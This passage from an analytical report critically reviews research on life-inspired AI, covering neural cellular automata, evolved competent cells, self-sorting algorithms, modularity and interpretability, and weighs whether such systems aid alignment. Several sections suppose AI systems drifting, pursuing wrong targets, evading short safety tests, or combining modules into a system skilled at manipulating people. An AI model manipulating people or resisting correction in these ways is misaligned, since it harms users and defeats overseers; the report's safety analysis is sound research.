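The task is also small. The lizard image is 40 by 40 pixels with four values each, or 6,400 numbers, so the network is larger than the picture it rebuilds. An ordinary program could store the picture and repair any damage perfectly by repainting the wrong pixels. The automaton has the advantage of needing no stored picture and no part with access to the whole image. That would be valuable in a swarm of robots, where any one machine might fail, but it matters much less on a single reliable computer.

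Masumori and colleagues investigated how much of the lizard takes part in a repair. The lizard's cells keep making tiny adjustments even after it is fully formed. The researchers erased a circle with a radius of five cells and drew a larger circle around it. Outside the larger circle, they blocked only adjustments of 0.01 or less. They did this ten times in each of eight trained automata. Repair was measurably worse until the larger circle reached a radius of 14 cells, which took in about 74% of the living cells. So repairing a small hole depends on tiny changes across most of the body. The exact radius is uncertain because they tested only eight automata, and the blocked adjustments probably include ordinary upkeep as well as signals about the damage.

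Purely local signalling does not seem to be the best way to get this robustness. In *BraiNCA*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) gave the cells some long-range connections and an attention mechanism, which lets a cell give more weight to some incoming messages than others. These automata learned faster and withstood damage better than the standard kind on two tasks, growing a shape and controlling movement. Both additions come from the brain-inspired tradition, so the improvement is some support for combining the two approaches.

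### Does evolution work faster with competent cells?

*Evolutionary Implications of Multi-Scale Intelligence* (Hartl, Risi and Levin, 2024) used simulated evolution to compare competent cells with passive ones on the same task. The main target was a Czech flag on an eight-by-eight grid, where each cell had to end up blue, white or red.

Each simulated genome had two parts. One listed the starting state of every cell, which took 256 numbers. The other set the parameters of a small network that all the cells shared, which had fewer than 200 parameters in its basic form. The cells had 25 steps to produce the flag, while random noise disturbed every cell at every step. An evolutionary algorithm scored the results of 96 genomes, bred the next generation from the better ones, and repeated this for up to 2,000 generations. A genome gained one point for each correct cell and lost one for each wrong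 cell, with a small bonus for holding the complete flag, but the cells themselves never received a score. The researchers counted the task as solved at an average score of 64.

Hartl and colleagues varied competency with one parameter, the probability that a cell carries out the change its network proposes. At 0% the network has no effect, so evolution has to encode the flag directly in the starting states. In one pair of runs, evolution needed 668 generations to solve the task by direct encoding and 428 with competent cells, about a third fewer. The researchers selected these two runs as typical examples, but the averages over at least 15 runs at each combination of settings are more informative. In the table, noise is given as a fraction of the largest change a cell can make in one step.

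| Noise | Fastest competency setting | Direct encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Fastest |
| 0.125 | 25% | Slower |
| 0.25 | 50% | Slower |
| 0.375 | 50% | No solution in 2,000 generations |
| 0.5 | 50% | No solution in 2,000 generations |

Competent cells help when there is noise, and the benefit grows with the noise, but full competency was never the fastest setting. Hartl and colleagues suspect that cells with untrained networks do harm early on by overwriting starting patterns that were already good. When the competency level could itself evolve, most populations ended near 0% with little or no noise and near 100% with high noise. A few became stuck at high competency without any noise, apparently by chance.

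Direct encoding was bound to fail at high noise because nothing repairs the flag. Random disturbances add up with the square root of the number of steps, so noise of 0.5 over 25 steps moves a cell's values by about $0.5 \times \sqrt{25} = 2.5$, and those values can only range from −3 to 3. The comparison therefore shows that correcting errors is better than not correcting them. To show whether cooperation among cells adds anything, it would need a middle case, such as cells that drift back to their own starting values without communicating. Counting generations also overstates the competent cells' advantage, because each generation takes more computing when every cell has to run a network.

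The results were similar for a harder target, a smiley face of nine by nine cells. Competent cells did better only at noise of 0.25 or more, and they needed larger networks. Hartl and colleagues ran evolution only two or three times per setting for this target, so the confirmation is weak.

The results on changed conditions are better evidence of adaptability. Automata that had evolved at noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 still performed well when run for 100 steps instead of 25, with noise of up to 1, and they held the flag far longer than evolution had required. One automaton that had evolved full competency without any noise kept a perfect flag for at least 25 steps at a noise level of 0.25. Under stronger noise, its average score stayed above 40 to 50, which corresponds to 52 to 57 correct cells out of 64.

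Hartl and colleagues then took populations that could already make the Czech flag and selected for six other flags in the same colours. The most competent populations needed as few as 10 generations for a flag of one colour and about 20 for flags of two colours, whereas evolving the Czech flag from scratch took well over 100. A population with a head start should beat one without, but the more competent populations also usually adapted faster than less competent ones that had already evolved the Czech flag. This is because their cells had acquired something they could reuse for new flags, whereas a directly encoded flag has to be rewritten cell by cell.

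Ken Stanley, an AI researcher at Lila Sciences, cautions in Quanta Magazine that natural evolution has no target, such as an ideal fish, so lessons from automata trained towards one may not hold in nature. That objection matters less for engineering, where designers do have targets. A bigger limitation is that the theory is about many competent layers, but the experiment tests only one. Hartl and colleagues count 12 scales in the model, from the single gene to their own comparison of evolutionary runs, but only the cells correct errors.

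### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for competency in something much simpler, programs that sort a list of numbers. Normally one program surveys the list and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number its own copy of the sorting rule and ran all the copies at once, as a loose model of organs moving into place along a body. Adam Goldstein was affiliated with Astonishing Labs, the company that funds Levin's laboratory.

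They converted three textbook methods in this way. In bubble sort, a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger. In insertion sort, a number moves left past a larger neighbour, but only once everything to its left is in order. In selection sort, each number's target starts as the leftmost position. The number takes that position if it is smaller than the one already there. Otherwise, its target moves one place to the right.

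In the bubble version, neighbouring numbers swap places when they are in the wrong order. In the list 2 4 1 3, the 4 and the 1 swap first, giving 2 1 4 3. Then the 2 and the 1 swap, and so do the 4 and the 3, giving the sorted list 1 2 3 4.

| List | Neighbouring pairs in the wrong order | All pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column gets worse before it gets better. Zhang and colleagues call this delayed gratification, a temporary move away from a goal that helps reach it later, and they treat it as a sign of basic intelligence. But the last column never gets worse, because every move in bubble sort and insertion sort swaps two neighbours that are in the wrong order, which reduces the number of wrong pairs in the whole list by exactly one. Whether the list ever moves away from its goal therefore depends on which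 column the observer uses to measure progress.

Zhang and colleagues' main evidence that the retreats solve a problem comes from lists with "frozen" numbers, which do not move when the rule requires it. As the researchers increased the frozen numbers from none to three, their index of delayed gratification rose from 0.24 to 0.37 in bubble sort and from 1.10 to 1.19 in insertion sort. The index also tended to rise in the ordinary versions of both methods. Frozen numbers do not change the arithmetic, so even in these lists no move increases the number of pairs in the wrong order. The competency in bubble and insertion sort is therefore the observers' interpretation. In selection sort, numbers can jump over others and may move away from their goal, but the researchers found no clear trend.

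The fault tolerance is more real. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of frozen number. The first kind cannot start a move, but others can move it. If the 1 in the list above is frozen like this, the 4 starts the first exchange, the 2 starts the next, and the list still gets sorted. Either of two neighbours can correct their order, and with one such number in a list of 100, the bubble version finished without errors. The second kind cannot move at all. If the 1 is fixed in place, the list stays at 2 4 1 3 forever. Every number is then in the wrong place, but the researchers' measure of error records only one mistake because it compares only neighbouring pairs.

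With one immovable frozen number, the self-sorting versions of bubble sort and selection sort averaged 1.91 and 1.0 errors. The self-sorting versions made fewer errors than the ordinary ones with both kinds of frozen number. But the ordinary versions are an easy baseline because they never check whether a move succeeded. A fairer comparison would be with a central program that detects a failed move and tries another.

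The self-sorting lists also needed about as many moves as the ordinary ones for bubble sort and insertion sort. Bubble sort took 2,449 moves on average and insertion sort 2,483. The counts had to be similar because a shuffled list of 100 numbers has on average $100 \times 99 / 4 = 2{,}475$ pairs in the wrong order, and each move fixes one. When comparisons were counted as well, self-sorting reduced the total work by a factor of 1.5 for bubble sort and 2.03 for insertion sort. The self-sorting version of selection sort took 11 times as many moves as the ordinary one and slightly more work in total. All three methods are slow on long lists because the work grows roughly with the square of the list's length. Merge sort, a standard fast method, sorts 100 numbers with fewer than 600 comparisons.

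Zhang and colleagues then randomly assigned one of two sorting rules to each number in a list. The lists still got sorted, but numbers with the same rule clustered together along the way. On a scale where 0.5 means random mixing, clustering peaked at 0.72 for bubble and selection, 0.69 for selection and insertion, and 0.65 for bubble and insertion. In control lists, where both labels stood for the same rule, the peaks were 0.65, 0.57 and 0.61. The effect is real but modest. The researchers write that the numbers act as though they have "a strong affinity for each other", although the rules don't include one. They also accept that the clustering could arise because selection sort moves numbers to their places faster, which would group numbers by speed without any affinity between them.

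Competent parts help the whole only if their goals are compatible. When half of the rules sorted upwards and the other half downwards, the lists settled into a partly ordered state instead of becoming fully sorted in either direction.

### Bennett's theorem

Michael Timothy Bennett has tried to prove that competence at every layer makes a system adaptable. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), he argues that living things adapt efficiently because every layer of them can adapt. In most AI systems, only the software at the top learns, while the chips and instruction sets below stay fixed. He compares such systems to "inflexible bureaucracies that adapt only top-down".

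By intelligence Bennett means how little data and energy a system needs in order to adapt. His argument uses a few further terms:

- An *abstraction layer* is a level at which one can describe a system while ignoring the details below, as when a programmer writes in Python without thinking about the processor. Its *vocabulary* is the finite set of basic facts that the layer can express.
- A *policy* is a constraint on what the system does. A *completion* of a policy adds further commitments that are compatible with it.
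- The *weakness* of a policy is the number of its completions, written $|\mathrm{Ext}(\pi)|$ for a policy $\pi$. A weak policy leaves many options open. For example, "the lawyer was paid at least $5" is weaker than "the lawyer was paid at least $6".
- The *utility* of a task, $\epsilon$, measures how much freedom the task leaves. It is the weakness of the weakest policy that does the task correctly, minus the number of correct outputs, $|O|$.

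Bennett also assumes that each layer provides the vocabulary for the layer above it. His theorem, the Law of the Stack, states that for any layer $i$

$$\epsilon_{i+1} + |O_{i+1}| \le 2^{|\mathrm{Ext}(\pi_i)|}.$$

The proof is a counting argument. Each completion at the lower layer supplies at most one item of vocabulary to the layer above. Because each item is either in a statement or not, $n$ items can form at most $2^n$ statements. A policy's completions are statements, so a policy has at most $2^n$ of them. If the lower layer leaves three completions open, the upper layer has at most $2^3 = 8$ statements, and if it leaves ten, the limit is 1,024.

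The proof is sound but too weak to support the argument. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a system may fall far below it. The limit also rises so fast that it rarely matters. A lower layer with 300 completions allows $2^{300}$ statements in the layer above, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A larger problem is that leaving options open is different from adapting. The theorem is about how many options a lower layer leaves open at a given moment, and a layer can leave many open without ever changing. A computer processor, for example, is fixed, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory. Bennett argues that a lower layer that learns can give the layers above a more useful vocabulary. This separate claim is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

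The link from weakness to efficient learning comes from Bennett's earlier work. He reports experiments in which a system that preferred weak policies outperformed one that preferred simple policies by 110 to 500%. Those experiments compared two ways of choosing a policy, not systems with adaptable and frozen lower layers. Bennett also mentions human brain cells in a dish that learned to play the video game Pong from less experience than a conventional learning program. But brain cells differ from software in many other ways, so we can't conclude that adaptable layers were the reason. For future work, he proposes varying which layers may adapt and measuring what happens, which is the right experiment. His argument also depends on how he defines intelligence. He concedes that if intelligence means performance across many tasks, one could argue that large language models already surpass many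 living things.

### Does adaptability help alignment?

Adaptability helps a system maintain its target, even if the target is wrong. Someone trying to erase part of an unwanted lizard would have to keep erasing because it would grow back. Training for robustness can also have unintended effects. Alexander Mordvintsev, who led the 2020 work, told Quanta Magazine that when he trained an automaton to protect its lizard's eyes against damage, it sometimes grew extra eyes, so that the lizard had three.

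Systems can also drift, even when their rules are fixed. Some of the 2020 automata that had learned only to grow a pattern later exploded or decayed. The automaton that Hartl and colleagues evolved without noise kept the flag perfectly in some long runs, but in others the flag soon fell apart. A tester who stopped too early could have approved any of these automata. A pattern's appearance can also mislead, because its hidden state may still be disturbed. In the lizards that Masumori and colleagues damaged, the hidden state took hundreds of steps to return to its usual pattern, much longer than a new lizard takes to grow.

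A system that also rewrites its own rules, as Pezzulo and Levin propose, could drift much further. These experiments are evidence about recovery and reuse, but they don't show how a system behaves when it keeps learning on its own. The automata do not learn after training, the sorting rules never change, and in the flag experiments an outside algorithm did all the relearning.

Bennett's theory shows a tension between adaptability and predictability. If two policies pass the same tests, he would choose the weaker one, because it has fewer unnecessary constraints and so is less likely to be wrong in a new situation. But the weaker policy also permits a wider range of behaviour, so the tests are a poorer guide to what the system will do next. He recommends removing every constraint that the design goal does not strictly require, so a safety rule would survive only if the designers had made safety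 part of the goal and foreseen the need for that rule.

Adaptability would be more clearly useful for alignment if people could control a system's target and let it adapt only how it reaches that target. Early signs suggest that people can select the target. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review of neural cellular automata, describes versions whose hidden channels let one starting cell grow into several different shapes. A stricter test would give a trained system a target absent from its training, damage the system, run it far beyond its training period, and check whether it ever returns to the old target.

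## Would they be more modular?

A network is modular if its parts form groups that are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other. Dehghani and Levin expect modules to make AI more stable and easier to repair. Testing this requires a way to measure modularity and evidence about what produces it.

### Measuring modularity

The obvious measure is the number of connections that run between groups, but Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out a flaw: anyone can bring that number down to zero by putting the whole network into one group. The standard measure, $Q$, instead compares the connections inside the groups with the number that chance would put there:

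$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of connections in the network, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of connection ends attached to that group's members. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group if someone cut every connection and rejoined the ends at random.

Two triangles joined by a single connection form a network with seven connections, six of them inside the triangles. Each connection has two ends, and each triangle holds seven of the 14 ends, so $Q = 6/7 - (1/4 + 1/4) \approx 0.36$. If every one of the six points connects to every other, only six of the 15 connections are inside the same two groups, and $Q$ falls to $6/15 - 1/2 = -0.1$. With two equal groups, $Q$ cannot exceed 0.5.

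Newman tried the measure on friendships in an American karate club that later split in two after a dispute. The division his method found matched the real one exactly. But a search for the best division will find groups with a positive $Q$ even in a random network, so a score means little unless it is compared with scores from random networks.

### Wiring and function

$Q$ measures structural modularity, or how strongly the wiring divides into groups. Engineers who want to repair a system care more about functional modularity, or whether each group does its own job. Neuroscientists test for this by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a different region does the reverse.

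Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how far wiring determines function. They built networks with two halves of 100 artificial neurons each and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if they differed. Each half therefore needed only one bit of information from the other and could specialise in its own digit. They varied the number of connections between the halves, trained the networks, and measured specialisation in three ways. One was to change only the digit shown to one half and check whether activity in the other half stayed the same.

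At a $Q$ of 0.35, about the score of the two triangles, the halves were hardly specialised. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves were present. The remaining measure rose earlier, but only slightly until $Q$ reached about 0.4. This is a toy task, but it divides so neatly that it ought to favour specialisation.

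Neural cellular automata show the same gap. Masumori and colleagues grew a lizard on a 72-by-72 grid. Splitting that grid down the middle cuts only about 1% of the links between neighbouring cells, which gives a $Q$ of about 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two halves. Yet repairing a small hole in the lizard depended on tiny adjustments in about three quarters of its living cells. The grid has a high $Q$ because each cell interacts only with its neighbours, whether or not different regions do different jobs.

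### How much do modules save?

The watchmaker parable comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which also estimates how much faster Hora, the modular watchmaker, works than Tempus. Each watch has 1,000 parts, with a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added. Hora builds 100 modules of ten parts, combines them into ten larger modules, and joins those into a watch, for a total of 111 assemblies of ten pieces each.

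Let $S_k$ be the average number of steps it takes to put $k$ pieces together, and $p$ the chance of an interruption. To add the last piece, a watchmaker first has to assemble the other $k-1$. The last step then succeeds with probability $1-p$, and a failure means starting again. So

$$S_k = \frac{S_{k-1}+1}{1-p}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad S_k = \frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, assembling ten pieces takes an average of 10.57 steps, so Hora needs about 1,174 steps to finish a watch. Tempus needs 2,316,257, about 1,970 times as many.

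Simon's own figure was 4,000. He reasoned that Hora must finish 111 assemblies for each one of Tempus's, but that Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per finished assembly and loses 20 times as much work in each interruption (100 parts against five). This gives $20{,}000 \times 20 / 111$, or about 3,600, which he rounded up. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of MIT teaching notes, traces the mistake to the factor of 20. That factor compares the work lost per interruption, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten steps. Hora's average attempt takes 9.56 steps and Tempus's takes 100, so the right factor is about 10.5. With that correction, and without the rounding, Simon's method also gives about 1,970.

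Hora's advantage shrinks quickly as interruptions become rarer, and this matters more than its exact size. If the chance of an interruption is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same formula gives Tempus 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116, an advantage of only about 1.5 times. With no interruptions, Tempus needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110, because Hora has extra joins to make. So modules add work, which is worthwhile only when things go wrong often enough. Saltzer lists other drawbacks that Simon left out. A modular design may need more components or rule out a function that the system needs, and the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

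### Dense connections and instability

Gardner and Ashby's argument for modules is about running a system rather than building it. They simulated systems of four, seven and ten randomly connected parts, each of which would settle after a disturbance if left alone. As the connections became denser, the systems stayed stable up to a critical point and then quite suddenly became unstable. The instability comes from feedback, because a disturbance in one part spreads to the parts it affects and some of it comes back. If it comes back faster than the first part can settle, the disturbance grows.

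The ecologist Robert May later worked out the critical point for large systems. As *Population Structure Plays a Key Role in Community Stability* states it, a random system is almost certain to be stable if

$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < 1,$$

where $S$ is the number of parts, $C$ is the chance that any two of them interact, and $\sigma$ is the typical strength of an interaction, relative to how fast a part settles by itself. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, each part can interact with up to about 100 others. Beyond that, the system is likely to be unstable however well behaved its parts are.

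Modules might help by keeping disturbances local. On Gardner and Ashby's figures, a system of 12 parts with 15% of the possible connections is almost never stable. If the same number of connections is packed into three groups of four, with none between the groups, the system is stable 35% of the time. But it is then really three small systems.

In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) simulated communities of 1,000 species divided into two groups, or modules, that interacted with each other. The modules made a community moderately more stable when they were about the same size and species on average held one another back. In other conditions, they mostly made no difference or made the community less stable. When the researchers added a realistic food chain, with larger species eating smaller ones, the benefit almost vanished.

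Real systems aren't randomly connected either. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* finds that May's theory cannot predict the stability of real food webs, which have many weak interactions and a few strong ones. Training shapes the connections in an AI system too, so Dehghani and Levin rely too heavily on Gardner and Ashby when they present modules as the answer to instability. The safer conclusion is that adding connections among competent parts can destabilise them, and that engineers should check for this.

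### What makes modules evolve?

Simulated evolution doesn't normally produce modules. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, networks that evolve towards a constant goal are usually not modular, and even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its score but make its modules less distinct.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found one way around this in 2005. They kept changing the goal, but every goal combined the same sub-goals. In one version, a small neural network received input from an artificial retina with eight pixels. The goal switched between detecting whether there were objects on both the left and the right and detecting whether there was an object on either side. The networks evolved a separate module for each sub-goal, so when the goal changed, evolution only had to rewire the connections between modules.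 Bacteria provide some support from nature, since those that live in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than those in stable ones.

But not every kind of change makes networks more modular. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, parasites kept changing the targets of simulated hosts, and the hosts' networks did not become more modular under any combination of settings. The form of the mutations can also decide the result. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, goals made up of separate sub-goals led to modules when mutations multiplied the strength of a connection by a random number, but not when they added a random number to it. Multiplying keeps a connection that is near zero close to zero.

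Penalising connections also produces modules, even when the goal never changes. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used the same retina, and the networks had to determine whether there were objects on both sides. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, and ran the experiment 50 times with each of two selection rules. One rule rewarded only correct answers. The other also favoured short connections, but only a quarter of the time, so accuracy mattered more.

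| Median result, unless stated | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to switch from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to switch from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, the researchers started from networks that had already mastered the first task, so the modular networks' faster switching isn't just due to a better starting score. But the new task used the same sub-problems as the old one, so the experiment doesn't show that modular networks would adapt faster to a task that divides up differently.

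Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Both modular and non-modular networks could perform the task perfectly, so selection for accuracy alone does not favour modules. Among the perfect networks, those with the lowest connection cost were modular. Making mutations delete connections more often than they added them did not have the same effect as selecting for low connection cost. Selecting for low connection cost raised $Q$ even on a task that needed all the pixels at once and had no natural division, so a high $Q$ does not prove that a network has divided its task into real sub-problems.

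A multiscale competency architecture needs modules within modules, and these don't evolve by default either. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that networks evolved to be modular and hierarchical, and adapted faster, when there was a connection cost. Without one, they did not evolve a hierarchy even when the task was hierarchical.

None of this depends on competent parts, since Clune and colleagues evolved ordinary layered neural networks. Engineers could put a similar cost on connections when they train a conventional AI system. If designers train a life-inspired system only to produce the right output, there is no particular reason to expect it to develop functional modules. A useful experiment would be to train both kinds of system on the same tasks, with and without a connection cost, and then test each for double dissociations.

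### Modules in today's AI

Some conventional systems have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network sends each word or word fragment to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, while the rest stay idle. Engineers use this design mainly to save computation. Béna and Goodman's result is a reason not to assume that the separate experts divide up the work in a way people would recognise. The experts in a layer all read from and add to the same set of numbers, and training usually pushes the router to spread the load evenly among them.

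Other networks specialise without being designed to. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of image-recognition networks, whose early layers detect edges and textures while later layers respond to more complex features. It treats modularity as a very pronounced form of this specialisation. Most networks don't seem to be modular by that standard, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things.

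Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have missed modules by looking for them in groups of neurons rather than in combinations of neurons' activity (subspaces, in mathematical terms). Suppose a network has two neurons and two jobs, one that depends on the quantity $a$ and one that depends on $b$. If one neuron's activity is $a+b$ and the other's is $a-b$, both neurons take part in both jobs, and deleting either one damages both. But the sum of the two activities depends only on $a$, and the difference only on $b$. Setting the sum to zero therefore removes $a$ and leaves $b$ intact, so the network has a separate module for each job.

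To find such modules, Saha and colleagues trained a mathematical transformation to separate two chosen tasks, then deleted one subspace at a time and measured how much performance fell. They used small networks that had learned 11 tasks of the kind psychologists give to people and animals. They mainly compared responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with judging which of two stimuli was stronger. The neurons in each network used one of two formulas, softplus or tanh, to turn input into output. In the table, a higher score means a cleaner double dissociation and zero means none.

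| What the researchers deleted | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more flexible transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

So the tanh networks do have modules that a neuron-by-neuron search misses, although these modules are less separate than those in the softplus networks. This is also an easy case, because the two tasks have nothing in common.

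The test on language models was less direct. Saha and colleagues looked for one subspace that captured a sentence's meaning and another that captured its grammar. They then checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours were paraphrases in the first subspace and sentences with the same grammatical template in the second. This can show that a model holds the two kinds of information in separable form, but not that someone could delete its grammar without damaging its handling of meaning. The method also finds only modules researchers already know to look for, since they have to supply examples of each function.

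Even so, conventional networks clearly have more modular structure than their individual neurons suggest. This makes it harder for life-inspired AI to improve on them, and nobody has yet shown that it is more modular.

### What modules would do for safety

Modules could greatly reduce the number of tests a network needs. The eight-pixel retina has 256 possible patterns. If the two halves of a network are completely separate, and each passes on only a yes or a no, a tester can check 16 patterns on the left, 16 on the right, and the four ways of combining the answers, for a total of 36 tests instead of 256. For a retina of 40 pixels, it would be about two million instead of a trillion. But if even a few connections carry other information between the halves, the tester can no longer rely on the smaller set of tests.

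Modules would also help engineers replace a faulty part, as the quick switches in Clune and colleagues' experiment suggest. Engineers could remove a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon, by removing a part only if that ability had a module to itself. Much of the chemistry used to make a weapon is also used to make medicines, so deleting it would damage the system's knowledge of medicines too. Polycomputing would make abilities harder to remove, because each part would do several jobs at once.

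Testing parts separately misses dangers that come from how they interact. In Béna and Goodman's network, each half could read its own digit perfectly and the network could still give the wrong answer, because the answer also depends on the one bit that the halves exchange. A more capable system might combine a module that plans well with one that predicts how people will react, and the combined system could be good at manipulating people even though both modules passed their tests. Groups of AI agents raise the same problem on a larger scale.

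Weak interactions can also take a long time to show up. Simon describes a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in each room reach the same temperature within hours, but the whole building takes days to do so. Simon calls such systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that their modules behave almost independently in the short run but influence one another in the long run. A safety test that lasts hours could miss an effect that takes days, especially in a system that keeps learning.

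If an engineer removes a module from a system with competent parts, its neighbours may take over its job, much as a damaged lizard grows back. This is useful after an accident, but not when the engineer wants to remove an ability permanently. It would also make double dissociations harder to find, because removing a part that does an important job might cause no lasting loss.

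## Would they be easier to interpret?

Some people expect life-inspired AI to be easier to interpret because its specialised parts could be studied one at a time. Others hope to understand and steer a system through its setpoints without tracing every mechanism, as Levin's laboratory does when it changes a flatworm's voltage pattern and leaves the cells to build a second head. These hopes conflict because a competent part can reach its target in several ways. The more competent the parts are, the less anyone learns about the whole by inspecting how one of them is working at a given moment.

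### Networks with short connections

The best evidence that a system can be read part by part comes from brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Seeing is Believing*. In a brain, a long nerve fibre takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal, so neurons that communicate tend to sit close together. An ordinary artificial network has no distances between its neurons, so shuffling them within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change its output.

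Liu and colleagues give every neuron a position in space and train the network to minimise

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum d\,|w|.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction error. The sum runs over all connections, each with length $d$ and strength $w$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily connections are penalized relative to errors. (The full version adds a small penalty for each neuron's bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its input.) Training by small adjustments can get stuck with a few long connections, so every 200 steps the program checks whether swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, would lower the total penalty. A swap leaves the network's output unchanged. The idea of penalizing connections goes back to the simulated evolution of Clune and colleagues, but this version works with the way developers train networks today.

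The method works well on small problems with a known structure. One network had to compute two formulas from four numbers, with each formula using a different pair. It split into separate halves, which are obvious in a drawing of the network. Another learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points and ended up with only six useful hidden neurons, few enough for Liu and colleagues to write out the whole network as a formula.

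Modules can be easy to see but hard to understand. A third network learned to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, and formed three parallel branches. Removing any one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the branches seem to hold partial clues that the network has to combine. Liu and colleagues compare them to voters in a majority vote, but a vote among three reliable voters should survive the loss of one. An explanation of one network also may not fit another trained from almost the same starting weights. When the researchers changed those weights by about a millionth, the modules stayed mostly in place but the later connections came out quite different.

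Making the network easier to read slightly reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits, from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means a third more errors. Liu and colleagues say they tested the method on toy problems and do not know whether it works at larger scale.

Most later tests have stayed small. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies the method to recurrent networks with 400 hidden neurons that learned 20 simple cognitive tasks. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani used a program to search digit-reading networks for neurons that detect closed loops. The program copied a neuron's activity from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3, and measured how far this moved the output towards the output for an 8. Nainani reports that the search was faster and found better circuits in networks trained with the brain-inspired method.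 However, an 8 also has strokes on its left side that a 3 lacks, so the neurons may detect those instead of loops.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning. Its agents had to reach a goal on a four-by-four grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. With a strong penalty on connections, the networks formed one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement, but the agents succeeded somewhat less often. The researchers confirmed what each module did by editing its weights. As the penalty rose, the networks also relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles. They became easier to interpret partly because they used less information about hazards, which is a bad trade-off for a system that has to be safe.

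Some language models also have a brain-like layout. *TopoLM* (2024) describes one whose training encourages neighbouring units to be active together. The resulting clusters have recognisable meanings and resemble clusters in recordings from human brains. *Topoformer* (2025) reports a spatial layout in BERT, a larger language model, with little loss of performance. These layouts show where a model handles certain kinds of words, but they do not explain what it computes there.

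### Parts with several jobs

Polycomputing makes it much harder to interpret a system part by part. Suppose a component outputs the number 6. One neighbour responds to whether the number is even, and another to whether it is above 5. An engineer who has found only the first neighbour would expect no harm from changing the 6 to a 4, but the change would alter the second neighbour's behaviour. In a system that keeps rebuilding itself, other components may also start using the output later.

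Proponents of life-inspired AI count it as a strength when neurons have many unrelated roles. Dehghani and Levin call this a hallmark of biological efficiency and adaptability, and add that the flow of information in living things doesn't match the activity of individual neurons one-to-one. They are probably right about the efficiency. But people who study language models regard these neurons as a main obstacle to understanding, and some of them now train networks to have fewer. A designer who followed Dehghani and Levin on this point would be working against that effort.

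Redundancy hides mechanisms in another way. Nainani notes that some tests that replace a neuron's activity miss important neurons when a model has redundancy. The same could happen with a newt's kidney tubule. If blocking one mechanism that forms the tubule triggered the other, an experimenter who saw the intact tubule might conclude that the blocked mechanism had no role.

Parts are also harder to interpret when their role depends on context, because a description that is correct in one setting may be wrong in another. For example, "the signal for division" is a poor label for a chemical cue that makes cells divide in one tissue and kills them in another.

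Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but nobody can work out from the map alone what the worm will do. The map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't reliably show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to, and these molecules can change how a circuit behaves. In a study published in 2023, researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, recorded the others, and found that signals often spread differently from predictions based on the anatomy.

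AI developers are in a better position than worm biologists, because they know every connection strength and can repeat any experiment exactly. But even a complete map doesn't explain how a system works, as neuroscientists also found when they tried their standard methods on a microprocessor.

### Reading neural cellular automata

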